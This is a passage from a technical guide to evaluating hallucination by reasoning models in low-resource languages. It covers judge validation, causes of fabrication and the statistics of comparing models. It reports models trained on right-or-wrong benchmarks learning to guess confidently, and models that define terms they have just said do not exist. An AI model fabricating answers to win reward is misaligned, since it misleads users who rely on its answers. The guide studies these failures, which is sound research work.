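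Larionov and colleagues call Hebrew–English a low-resource pair. GPT-4o-mini was better at judging Hebrew–English translations than o3-mini at all three effort settings, where o3-mini's correlations ranged from 0.404 to 0.421. The advantage is small, and OpenAI has not confirmed that the two models are closely related. On English–German and Chinese–English, o3-mini did better at every setting.

Reasoning alone doesn't make a model a better judge. The other four pairs are more closely matched, and in three of them the standard model was the better judge of Hebrew. On consistency, the test here closest to detecting faithfulness errors, DeepSeek-R1 and R1 Qwen 32B did better than their standard counterparts, while the other three reasoning models did worse.

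These correlations measure agreement about quality, so they don't show how many hallucinations a judge would catch. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Larionov and colleagues did not test any model both with and without thinking. They also did not test output in a low-resource language, because the Hebrew texts were translated into English. Current reasoning models may do better, but an evaluator still has to check them in the test language.

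### How to validate a judge with native speakers

1. **Define the errors.** The written criterion should have separate labels for fabricated content, invalid words or inflections, the wrong language, abstentions and unclear cases. A judge that finds false dates may still overlook a wrong case ending.

2. **Sample real answers.** The sample should be random and cover each combination of language, model and mode. If 7% of answers contain a hallucination, 300 answers will include only about 21. That can be enough to correct an overall rate, since specificity matters most when hallucinations are rare, but it is too few to measure sensitivity to each type of error. Fabricated answers can fill this gap if the evaluator reports them separately.

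3. **Have two native speakers label every answer independently.** They need training examples and the same source or reference as the judge. They should not see the judge's verdict, the name of the model, the mode or the chain of thought. Abdaljalil and colleagues used two native speakers per language in this way and discarded edits that were ungrammatical, which were more common in Hindi and Turkish. Leaving them in could reward a judge for spotting bad grammar instead of false content.

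4. **Measure agreement before resolving differences.** Cohen's kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. In Abdaljalil and colleagues' project it fell from 0.83 in English to 0.74 in Hindi. If agreement is low, the criterion needs work before anyone uses the labels to test a judge. The speakers can then discuss the disputed answers and settle on a final label.

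5. **Run the judge on the same answers.** It should use the same prompt and settings as in the main test. The evaluator counts hallucinations caught and missed, correct answers passed and flagged, and missing verdicts. Missing verdicts need their own category, because counting them as correct can flatter a judge, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-14B.

6. **Correct each rate and give its margin of error.** Each language, model and mode needs its own sensitivity and specificity. If J is close to zero for any of them, the human labels alone are a safer basis for the rate, even if the sample is small.

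7. **Repeat the check after any change.** A new version of the judge, a new prompt or a new model under test can change the error rates. A small fresh sample will show whether the old figures still apply.

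## Finding out why a model fabricates

A hallucination rate shows how often a model fabricates, but not why. A model that gives *maktaba* as the feminine of *maktab* may not have learned that *maktab* has no feminine. It may have learned this, but also that any answer scores better than none in training. Its chain of thought may have led it away from the right answer, or it may have misinterpreted the request. These causes have different remedies. For example, more Arabic text would help a model that hasn't learned that the feminine doesn't exist, but not one that has learned this and gives a form anyway.

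### Knowing how words are built but not which ones exist

A model can learn a word ending from a modest amount of text because the same ending appears on thousands of words, but it has to learn exceptions one word at a time. In a small collection of text, most valid forms are missing along with the impossible ones, so the model has few clues to tell an impossible form from a rare one.

In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave a mathematical reason why such gaps lead to errors. They start from a yes-or-no problem called Is-It-Valid. Suppose the plausible outputs consist of a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half of the test items are valid outputs drawn from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can act as the classifier by accepting any output that it would write with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is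 the number of plausible errors. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_IIV is the share of Is-It-Valid items it misclassifies. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model assigns to all accepted outputs with their share of the training text.

The proof covers the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts 10% of the errors, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them at least 10% of the time. If it rejects valid outputs that make up 10% of the training text, the model must give rejected outputs a total probability within δ of 10%. The valid outputs among these have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid outputs each make up half of the test.

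Suppose each word has one valid form and 20 plausible wrong ones, and the model misclassifies 15% of Is-It-Valid items. If δ is zero, it writes a wrong form at least 30% − 5% = 25% of the time.

Pretraining keeps δ small because it pushes the model's probabilities towards those of the text, but post-training can increase it. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ, so the result does not imply that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product.

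For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the share of facts that the training text mentions only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. That term is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 90 for 10,000, so the bound is nearly useless for a very small collection. The bound applies to grammatical exceptions, such as which nouns lack a feminine form, but not to regular inflection, where a model can work out an unseen form from a rule.

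PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's English test of invented concepts, gives indirect support. Many of its terms imitate ordinary word-building, such as "entermolecule chemistry", which combines parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule". Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare real concepts, but at only 0.31 with the rate on common ones. The models therefore treated rare and invented concepts much alike, as the argument predicts.

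An evaluator can test for this cause in a low-resource language by asking the model to produce a form and, in a separate conversation, to judge whether that form is valid. A model that produces *maktaba* and also accepts it as the feminine of *maktab* probably lacks the knowledge. If the model rejects the form it produced, the error has another cause. The judging task also needs to include valid forms.

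### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, which is more than abstaining scores whenever p is above zero.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs c points. Guessing earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p > c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set c/(1 + c) equal to t, which gives

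c = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but by its own formula that penalty belongs to a threshold of 67%.)

#### A test with 13% null items

In YallaMorph, 13% of items are null, so a model that never answers "null" can still score 87%. The table compares the scores, in points, of three hypothetical models on a 100-item test with the same share of null items.

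| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all 87 valid items, invents 13 forms | 87 | 48 | −30 |
| Right on 70 valid items, answers "I don't know" to the rest | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Right on all valid items and all null items | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The penalty for wrong answers separates a model that invents forms from one that abstains when uncertain, but it doesn't make "null" score better than a guess. Let a be the probability that the model's best form is right and q the probability that the item is null. With a penalty of c, the form earns (1 + c)a − c on average and "null" earns (1 + c)q − c, so the form scores better whenever a > q, whatever the value of c. If the model has no information about an item except that 13% of all items are null, any form with a 14% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "null".

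To discourage invented forms, a test therefore has to either penalize giving a form on a null item more than answering "null" on a valid item, or average the accuracy on null and valid items with equal weight. The second option limits a model that never answers "null" to a score of 50%.

#### Evidence that models guess when they could abstain

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as simply right or wrong. They argue that developers who tune models for such benchmarks teach them to guess. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Guessing does raise scores on these benchmarks, but the argument does not prove that tuning for them caused any particular model to guess.

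PhantomBench shows that many models describe things that they say do not exist. The table gives the percentage of answers about invented terms in which the model did not abstain.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where does it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
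| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |

When asked directly, GPT-OSS-20B almost always denied that a term existed, yet it defined 41% of the terms when asked what they meant. Missing knowledge can't explain most of those definitions, but a habit of guessing or of accepting whatever a question assumes could. Counting abstentions also misses some fabrication. Jung and Gonen found false claims about related things in 17% of the 64 abstentions they read.

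Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt would help isolate the guessing habit. An evaluator can run the same items with confidence thresholds of 0%, 50% and 90%. If the model can distinguish null items from valid ones but guesses by habit, a higher threshold should reduce its invented forms much more than its correct ones. If it can't distinguish them, it will abstain about equally often on both. The evidence that habitual guessing causes fabrication is mostly from English, and a low-resource test would need either a correctly translated penalty or English instructions for every language.

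### Reasoning training

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only the final answer, so a chain of thought with an invented fact earns full reward if the answer is right. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that this training makes models hallucinate more, and they give three reasons.

- **Noisy updates.** If the model is right with probability p, only a share p of its attempts produce any learning signal. The variance of the signal relative to its squared average is (1 − p)/p, or 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%.
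- **Exploration.** To find rare right answers, the model has to keep trying unlikely ones, and many of those are false.
- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training gives it no reason to change.

All three should be worse in a low-resource language, where p is lower. A model that always answers *maktaba* would never try "IMPOSSIBLE", so it would never learn that this answer earns a point. Failing to try the rewarded answer explains why an old error survives training, but not why a new one appears. The need to explore during training also doesn't prove that the finished model guesses more.

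#### Li and Ng's comparisons

Li and Ng tested models on TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese. In HaluEval, the model has to pick the correct answer from two options. The table gives scores for four standard models and their reasoning counterparts, in that order. Higher scores are better.

| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
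|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 / 45.2 | 70.6 / 51.8 | 59.1 / 51.1 |
| GPT-4o / o1 | 59.0 / 62.4 | 62.6 / 70.2 | 53.1 / 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / R1 Llama 8B | 26.4 / 8.8 | 36.7 / 14.6 | 12.2 / 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B / R1 Qwen 7B | 36.7 / 6.9 | 38.4 / 11.6 | 32.0 / 3.1 |

The R1 models based on Llama and Qwen have the largest drops in score, but they are poor evidence about the effect of rewards because DeepSeek trained them to copy DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, without reinforcement learning. R1 Qwen 7B also started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics rather than the general model in the table. Its score of 11.6 on HaluEval is far below the 50 expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that many of its answers were unfinished or in the wrong format. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, beat GPT-4o on all three tests.

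To see where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers read 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from false steps in its chain of thought. Since they chose only questions that R1 got wrong, the sample can't show how often its reasoning corrected an error.

A training experiment by Li and Ng gives better evidence. They rewarded the final answer and also scored each sentence of the reasoning 1 if Wikipedia evidence supported it, −1 if the evidence contradicted it and 0 otherwise. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA and from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval. Training on the same data with only the final-answer reward did clearly worse on HaluEval. The choice of reward therefore matters, but the experiment required Wikipedia evidence and an automatic fact-checker, and few low-resource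 languages have both.

#### Which training pipelines help

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups reasoning models by how their developers trained them. Some developers use only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written chains of thought. Others use only reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on two sets of English factual questions before and after standard models were turned into reasoning models.

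| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both steps | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Both steps | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
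| Fine-tuning only | R1 Qwen 32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | R1 Llama 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

Models that went through both steps improved on both tests, and most of the others got worse on at least one. But Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves, and the models differ in data, size and developer as well as in pipeline. Only Qwen3-32B was tested with thinking both off and on. Its gain of 4.0 points on TriviaQA nearly matches the 3.95 points in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' results for the same model.

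They also looked for two faults in the wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model keeps returning to the same mistaken idea, often until it runs out of space. In a think-answer mismatch, the model reaches one answer in its reasoning but gives another. For example, one model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded the jazz band Red Hot Peppers, but answered Fred Hager. The study lists Keppard as correct, although the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.

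| Training | Flaw repetition | Think-answer mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 5.6–5.8% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement only | 14.7–17.8% | 4.3–4.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 9.7–17.9% | 1.0–1.7% |

These are percentages of wrong answers from one model per pipeline, with a language model as judge. Even in the worst case, the two faults account for less than a quarter of the wrong answers. A model stuck in flaw repetition may also never give an answer, so part of the fall in accuracy isn't due to fabrication.

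A model can't reliably abstain when it should if it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, asking each question ten times and treating the share of matching answers as confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both steps, but grew by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B.

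#### What later work found

The two studies had different results for DeepSeek-R1. It did better than V3 at recalling facts but worse on misconceptions and on choosing between answers, so the effect of reasoning training seems to depend on the task. Later results are also mixed. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues made a small model more precise by rewarding factual reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning model made fewer errors on biographies than its standard one.

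Abstention has improved less. Jung and Gonen cite AbstentionBench, a 2026 study in which reasoning training made models worse at declining unanswerable questions. In their own test, however, GPT-OSS-20B fabricated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on every type of question. Its fabrication rate fell from 72.7% to 43.9% on questions about where an invented term comes from. The real improvement may be smaller, because they counted only finished answers and the model often ran out of tokens at medium effort before finishing.

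Their results for Qwen3 suggest that recall and abstention can move in opposite directions. When asked where an invented event or other named thing was located, the 14-billion-parameter model fabricated an answer 16.1% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 43.1%. Yao and colleagues say the smaller Qwen3 models were trained by imitation alone, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through both steps. The increase could therefore come from the training, the size or both.

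The cleanest test would be to train one base model twice on the same questions, once rewarding only the final answer and once also rewarding true reasoning steps, and then count the invented forms each version produces in a low-resource language. An easier option is to test the versions that some developers release after each stage of training. All the training evidence above comes from English and Chinese.

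### Problems with the language itself

#### Misreading the question

Reasoning models often restate a question in English before they solve it, and an error in that restatement carries through the rest of their reasoning. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* by starting the chain of thought with a correct English translation of the question. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy on easy maths problems.

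| Language | Without the translation | With the translation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 95.2% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 87.7% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 88.0% |

They also took the final answer straight from the chain of thought, in case the model had solved the problem but written the answer badly in Swahili. That raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. By their formula, misunderstanding accounts for about 87% of the gap between Swahili and English, writing the answer for 3%, and reasoning for the remaining 10%.

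Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to spot misunderstandings and translated only the questions it flagged. Translating these questions, 19% of the total, raised average accuracy across ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating all of the questions raised it to 89.4%.

This is strong causal evidence from two low-resource languages, but the evidence is about accuracy in maths and science. A misread maths problem usually leads to a wrong number, not an invented word. The same intervention would work for factual questions. If fabrications fall when the model receives a correct translation, misreading caused them. Misreading is a less likely cause of the null-item failures in YallaMorph, where each prompt already included an English translation of the word.

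#### Reasoning in English, in the test language or in a mixture

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared two ways of making a model reason in the language of the question. Asking for it in the prompt often failed, and the models mostly reasoned in English. Starting the chain of thought with a sentence in the right language usually worked, but it lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions for all eight models in both Swahili and Yoruba. Qwen3-14B fell from 48% to 24% in Swahili and from 42% to 20% in Yoruba. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so scores below 25% probably include answers the scorer couldn't read.

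The researchers then swapped chains of thought between languages on maths problems. R1 Qwen 14B answered 87% of the Telugu questions correctly when given a Chinese chain, but only 40% of the Chinese questions when given a Telugu chain. The quality of the reasoning text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy. This difference may reflect a lack of training, since the gap between Greek and English reasoning almost disappeared in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's trained model.

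A model's answer may also depend too little or too much on its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of a chain of thought and checked whether the wrong number became the answer. With R1 Qwen 32B, it became the answer 12% of the time in English and 60% in Swahili. With Qwen3-14B, the figures were 7% and 10%. If the same holds for words, some models will be more likely to copy an invented word form from their reasoning into their answer in a low-resource language.

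Other models switch between languages as they reason. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found more switching on harder problems and in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. They then blocked all tokens outside a chosen script during reasoning. On logic puzzles in Hindi, allowing only Latin letters raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning, depending on the model. Allowing only the Hindi script gave the worst results.

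That experiment covered no clearly low-resource language, and logic puzzles don't require rare words. Restricting the script could even make results worse on a word-form test, because a model limited to Latin letters can't write out and compare Bengali or Arabic forms. An evaluator can check this by running the same items with unrestricted reasoning, with reasoning in English and with reasoning in the test language. The evaluator should count invented forms separately from wrong facts, since English reasoning may reduce one and increase the other.

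#### Weaker internal reasoning

Models can often work out an answer before writing it down. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured this by cutting off a chain of thought at different points and asking for the answer. Their score is higher when a model answers correctly before the answer has appeared in its chain of thought. On school maths, R1 Qwen 7B scored 0.38 in English, 0.15 in Telugu and 0.08 in Swahili. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in both Telugu and Swahili, a proportionally smaller gap.

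These scores suggest that models depend more on written reasoning in Swahili, so thinking should help more there. But a model that is rarely right will also have a low score. For R1 Qwen 7B, dividing the score by its average accuracy across the cut-off points gives 0.73 in English and 0.80 in Swahili. When it was right, it was therefore no less likely in Swahili to have reached the answer before it appeared in the written reasoning. A fair test would compare only questions that the model eventually answers correctly in both languages.

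#### Words split into many tokens

A model that processes a word in large pieces, or tokens, may fail to identify its letters. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. Kalai and colleagues note that models may receive the word as D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1 spelled it out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one. Reasoning might similarly help with an unfamiliar inflection, and token splitting may also explain the poor copying of Tsez sentences in Ginn and colleagues' test. Neither example proves that token splitting causes invented words, and V3 and R1 also differ in their post-training.

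An evaluator can show the model each word twice, once normally and once with spaces between the letters. If the model invents fewer forms with the spaced version, token splitting was part of the problem. Comparing words that split into few tokens with words that split into many is less reliable, because rare words usually split into more tokens, so the evaluator has to match the words by frequency.

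### What each cause predicts about thinking

| Cause | Expected effect of thinking | Evidence from low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown gaps in the vocabulary | Little, unless it helps recall a word the model has learned | No direct test of the cause |
| Habit of guessing | None, or harm if a longer search yields a more convincing guess | No test with stated penalties |
| Reward for final answers only | Harm, if training has taught unsupported steps | None; English and Chinese only |
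| Misread question | Help if the model can translate the question, otherwise little | Swahili and Telugu, in maths and science |
| Forced reasoning in the test language | Harm | Swahili, Yoruba and Telugu, on maths and general knowledge |
| Weak internal reasoning | Help | Swahili and Telugu, in maths |
| Token splitting | Help, if the model spells words out | Suspected in Tsez, not isolated |

Several causes can act at once, and their effects can cancel out. The simplest way to separate them is to test one set of null and valid items with thinking on and off under four conditions: the ordinary prompt, a stated penalty, a correct English translation of the full request, and spaces between the letters. If a condition reduces invented forms only when thinking is on, that points to a fault in the reasoning. If it works equally well in both modes, the problem lies in the model's knowledge, its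 processing of the text, or its threshold for answering.

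## Reporting the difference between models

A sound comparison can still mislead if the report omits how often each model abstained or gives a difference without a margin of error. The statistical studies cited in this section mostly analyse accuracy, and mostly use English data, but the same formulas work for invalid output in any language.

The main example is an invented test in which a model produces one form of each of 500 Icelandic nouns, first with thinking off and then with it on. All 500 items have a valid form, because items without one (null items) belong in a separate table.

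### The minimum table

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Model X 8B, release of 3 March 2026 | the same |
| Reasoning budget | none | 16,000 tokens |
| Prompt language | Icelandic | Icelandic |
| Items | 500 | 500 |
| Runs per item | 1 | 1 |
| Valid outputs | 375 | 355 |
| Invalid outputs | 100 | 120 |
| Abstentions | 25 | 25 |
| Cut-off outputs | 0 | 0 |
| Average forms per answer | 1.0 | 1.1 |
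| Median answer length | 1 word | 1 word |
| Median reasoning length | none | 310 words |

The counts of valid, invalid, abstained and cut-off outputs add up to the number of items, so a reader can calculate any rate from them. Researchers also have to state how they count an answer with several forms. In this example, an answer counts as invalid if any of its forms is invalid. If many answers contain extra forms, precision and recall belong in the table too.

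Longer answers have more room for errors. In ul Islam and colleagues' 30-language study, the longer answers in high-resource languages contained more hallucinated tokens, but the hallucination rate per token had almost no correlation with length (−0.05). A count of hallucinated tokens alone would have made the models look worse in the languages they handle best.

If a detector labelled the outputs, the report should name it and give its error rates for each language and mode. Under the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), researchers should state which languages they validated their LLM judge in and give a confidence estimate for each.

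### Error rates over all items and over attempted items

An error rate can use either of two denominators:

- error rate over all items = wrong answers / all items
- error rate over attempted items = wrong answers / items the model tried to answer

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take a test of 100 items, none of them null.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 100 | 50 |
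| Right | 60 | 25 |
| Wrong | 40 | 25 |
| Error rate over all items | 40% | 25% |
| Error rate over attempted items | 40% | 50% |

Model B gives fewer wrong answers than Model A, but a larger share of its answers are wrong. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, A scores 60 − 40c and B scores 25 − 25c. A scores higher unless a wrong answer loses more than about 2.3 points.

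The error rate over attempted items also compares the models on different questions, and B may have skipped the hard ones. A third figure, the error rate on the items that both models attempted, removes this problem. If A got 15 of B's 50 attempted items wrong, its error rate on them is 30%, compared with B's 50%.

Researchers also have to decide how to score answers that ignore the instructions. *ExpLang* (2026), which trains models to choose the language they reason in, reports two accuracies for tests that require a particular reasoning language. One leaves out answers whose reasoning was in the wrong language, and the other counts them as errors.

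In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek study, a large difference almost disappears when only answers with the requested final line are counted. Across all maths questions, Qwen3.6 scored 92.9 before the Greek training and 83.3 after it. Among answers that included the line, the scores were 96.0 and 95.8, so most of the apparent loss came from the answer format. The trained model left out the line on 18.2% of the maths questions and the original on 3.3%, so the second pair of scores again compares the models on different sets of questions.

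### Testing one paired difference

In the Icelandic example, the model abstained on the same 25 items in both modes. The other 475 divide as follows.

| | Valid with thinking on | Invalid with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Valid with thinking off | 335 | 40 |
| Invalid with thinking off | 20 | 80 |

Thinking turned 40 of the 500 outputs from valid to invalid (a transition ratio of 8%) and 20 from invalid to valid (4%), so the invalid rate rose by 4 percentage points.

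McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this difference. It uses only the 60 outputs that changed. If thinking had no overall effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and about 30 outputs would go each way. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67.

The p-value is about 0.01. If thinking made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur about once in 100 tests.

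Some software reports a slightly different result. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models. The library applies a small correction when at least 25 outputs have changed and calculates the exact probability when fewer have. With the correction, the statistic is 6.02 and the p-value is about 0.014. The report should identify which calculation it used.

The p-value doesn't give the size of the effect, so the report also needs an interval. The standard error of the difference is

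√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(60 − 400/500) / 500 = 1.54 percentage points.

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about 1 to 7 points.

Pairing the items makes this interval narrower. With only the two totals, 100 and 120 invalid outputs, an evaluator would have to treat the modes as separate samples. The interval would then run from about −1 to 9 points, and the same data would no longer show that thinking had any effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the paired difference and its standard error for this reason.

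The same calculation shows how many items a new test needs. If thinking changes 12% of outputs, as it does here, an evaluator needs about 580 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,350.

### Repeated runs

The interval above describes one run in each mode, and some answers change by chance between runs. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully prevent this. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites earlier work in which outputs varied enough to change model rankings, even under settings meant to be deterministic.

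Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation that comes from sampling answers from the variation that comes from choosing questions. When two models answer the same questions, sampling answers usually causes more of the variation in their score difference, so averaging several runs reduces it substantially. On HumanEval, an English test of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models had to reach about 11 points to be significant without averaging runs or pairing results by question, but only 2 to 4 points with both.

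Running each question more times reduces the variance of a model's average score, but with diminishing returns. Miller calculates that if question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

Repeated runs on the same item aren't independent, so an evaluator with five runs on 500 items should first calculate each item's share of invalid outputs in each mode, then subtract one share from the other. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the 500 differences divided by the square root of 500. This replaces McNemar's test, which needs a single yes-or-no result per item and mode.

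### Items that share a word or a source text

The example uses 500 different nouns, but a test could ask for five forms of each of 100 nouns. If the model confuses one noun with another, it may get all five forms wrong, so the test gives less information than one with 500 separate nouns. Using several sentences from one article or several questions about one passage causes the same problem.

Miller measured how much this matters for three English and multilingual tests. The correct standard error was 1.1 times the ordinary one for RACE-H, a reading test, 3.05 times for DROP, a reading test with many more questions per passage, and 1.88 times for MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages. In the Icelandic example, a ratio of 1.5 would widen the interval to between −0.5 and 8.5 points, and the effect would no longer be significant.

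Resampling gives a suitable interval without a special formula. A program draws nouns at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original test had, keeping all the forms of each noun. It then recalculates the difference between modes. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way because it asks each one in several wordings.

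Adding test items can't remove errors that come from the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 141 answers from a safety test. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Across the safety test and a test of political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones. An evaluator who relies on a judge should therefore repeat the comparison with a different judge. Messing also advises against averaging over reasoning modes as if they were different wordings of one prompt, because changing the mode may change what the test measures.

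### Testing many languages at once

Each test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. Across ten independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19% of the simulations. With real answers from six models to 1,497 English exam questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 3 did afterwards.

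Holm's method is a common correction. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/k, where k is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one fails. Icelandic's p-value of 0.01 would fail even if it were the smallest of ten languages, because the threshold would be 0.005. It would count as significant if the evaluator had named Icelandic in advance as the main test. Chandrahas stresses that k has to include every comparison the evaluator ran, even those left out of the report.

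### Comparing the effect with English

Suppose the same model also inflects 500 English words. Turning thinking on makes 15 valid outputs invalid and 10 invalid outputs valid, so the invalid rate rises from 5% to 6%. The 95% interval for this 1-point rise runs from −1 to 3 points.

The rise is significant in Icelandic and not in English, but this doesn't show that the two languages differ. To test that, the evaluator has to compare the two changes. If e is the invalid rate, the difference of differences is

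D = (e_Icelandic,on − e_Icelandic,off) − (e_English,on − e_English,off)

= (24 − 20) − (6 − 5) = 3 percentage points.

When the two languages use separate items, the standard error of D is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here √(1.54² + 1.00²), or 1.84 points. The interval for D runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. Because it includes zero, the test can't show that thinking does more harm in Icelandic. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points would require nearly 1,500 items per language.

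If the English items are translations of the low-resource ones, the evaluator can calculate D for each item and use the standard error of those values. This usually gives a narrower interval, because some items are hard in both languages.

Translated tests can also distort results. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 scored 17.6% lower in French than in English, and for some models the gap was larger in French than in Swahili or Telugu. French is a high-resource language, so a lack of training text is an unlikely cause, and the paper's title attributes the skewed results to translation errors and evaluation details. Such errors affect D less than they affect a simple gap between languages. An item with a wrong answer key usually counts as an error in both modes, so it reduces the measured effect of thinking rather than creating a false one.

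#### Absolute and relative changes

The invalid rate rose by 4 points in Icelandic and 1 point in English, but the relative increase was 20% in both. An evaluator could report that thinking had four times as large an effect in Icelandic as in English, or the same effect in both. The evaluator should choose one measure before the test and publish all four rates. Relative changes are especially misleading for rare errors, since a rise from one invalid output to two is a 100% increase.

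*IndicIFEval*, the instruction-following test, provides a real example of a difference of differences, because it gave Qwen3 models the same 321 prompts in English and 14 Indian languages. Thinking narrowed the gap between English and the Indian languages at nearly every model size. At larger sizes, this may partly be a ceiling effect, since models with 4 billion or more parameters scored between 85% and 88% in English in the main results, which left less room for improvement than in the Indian languages.

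### Averages over languages

An average across languages can hide opposite effects. If thinking raises the invalid rate by 4 points in three languages and lowers it by 1 point in seven, the average is a rise of half a point, which is not the result for any of the ten. A report should give the result for each language before any average.

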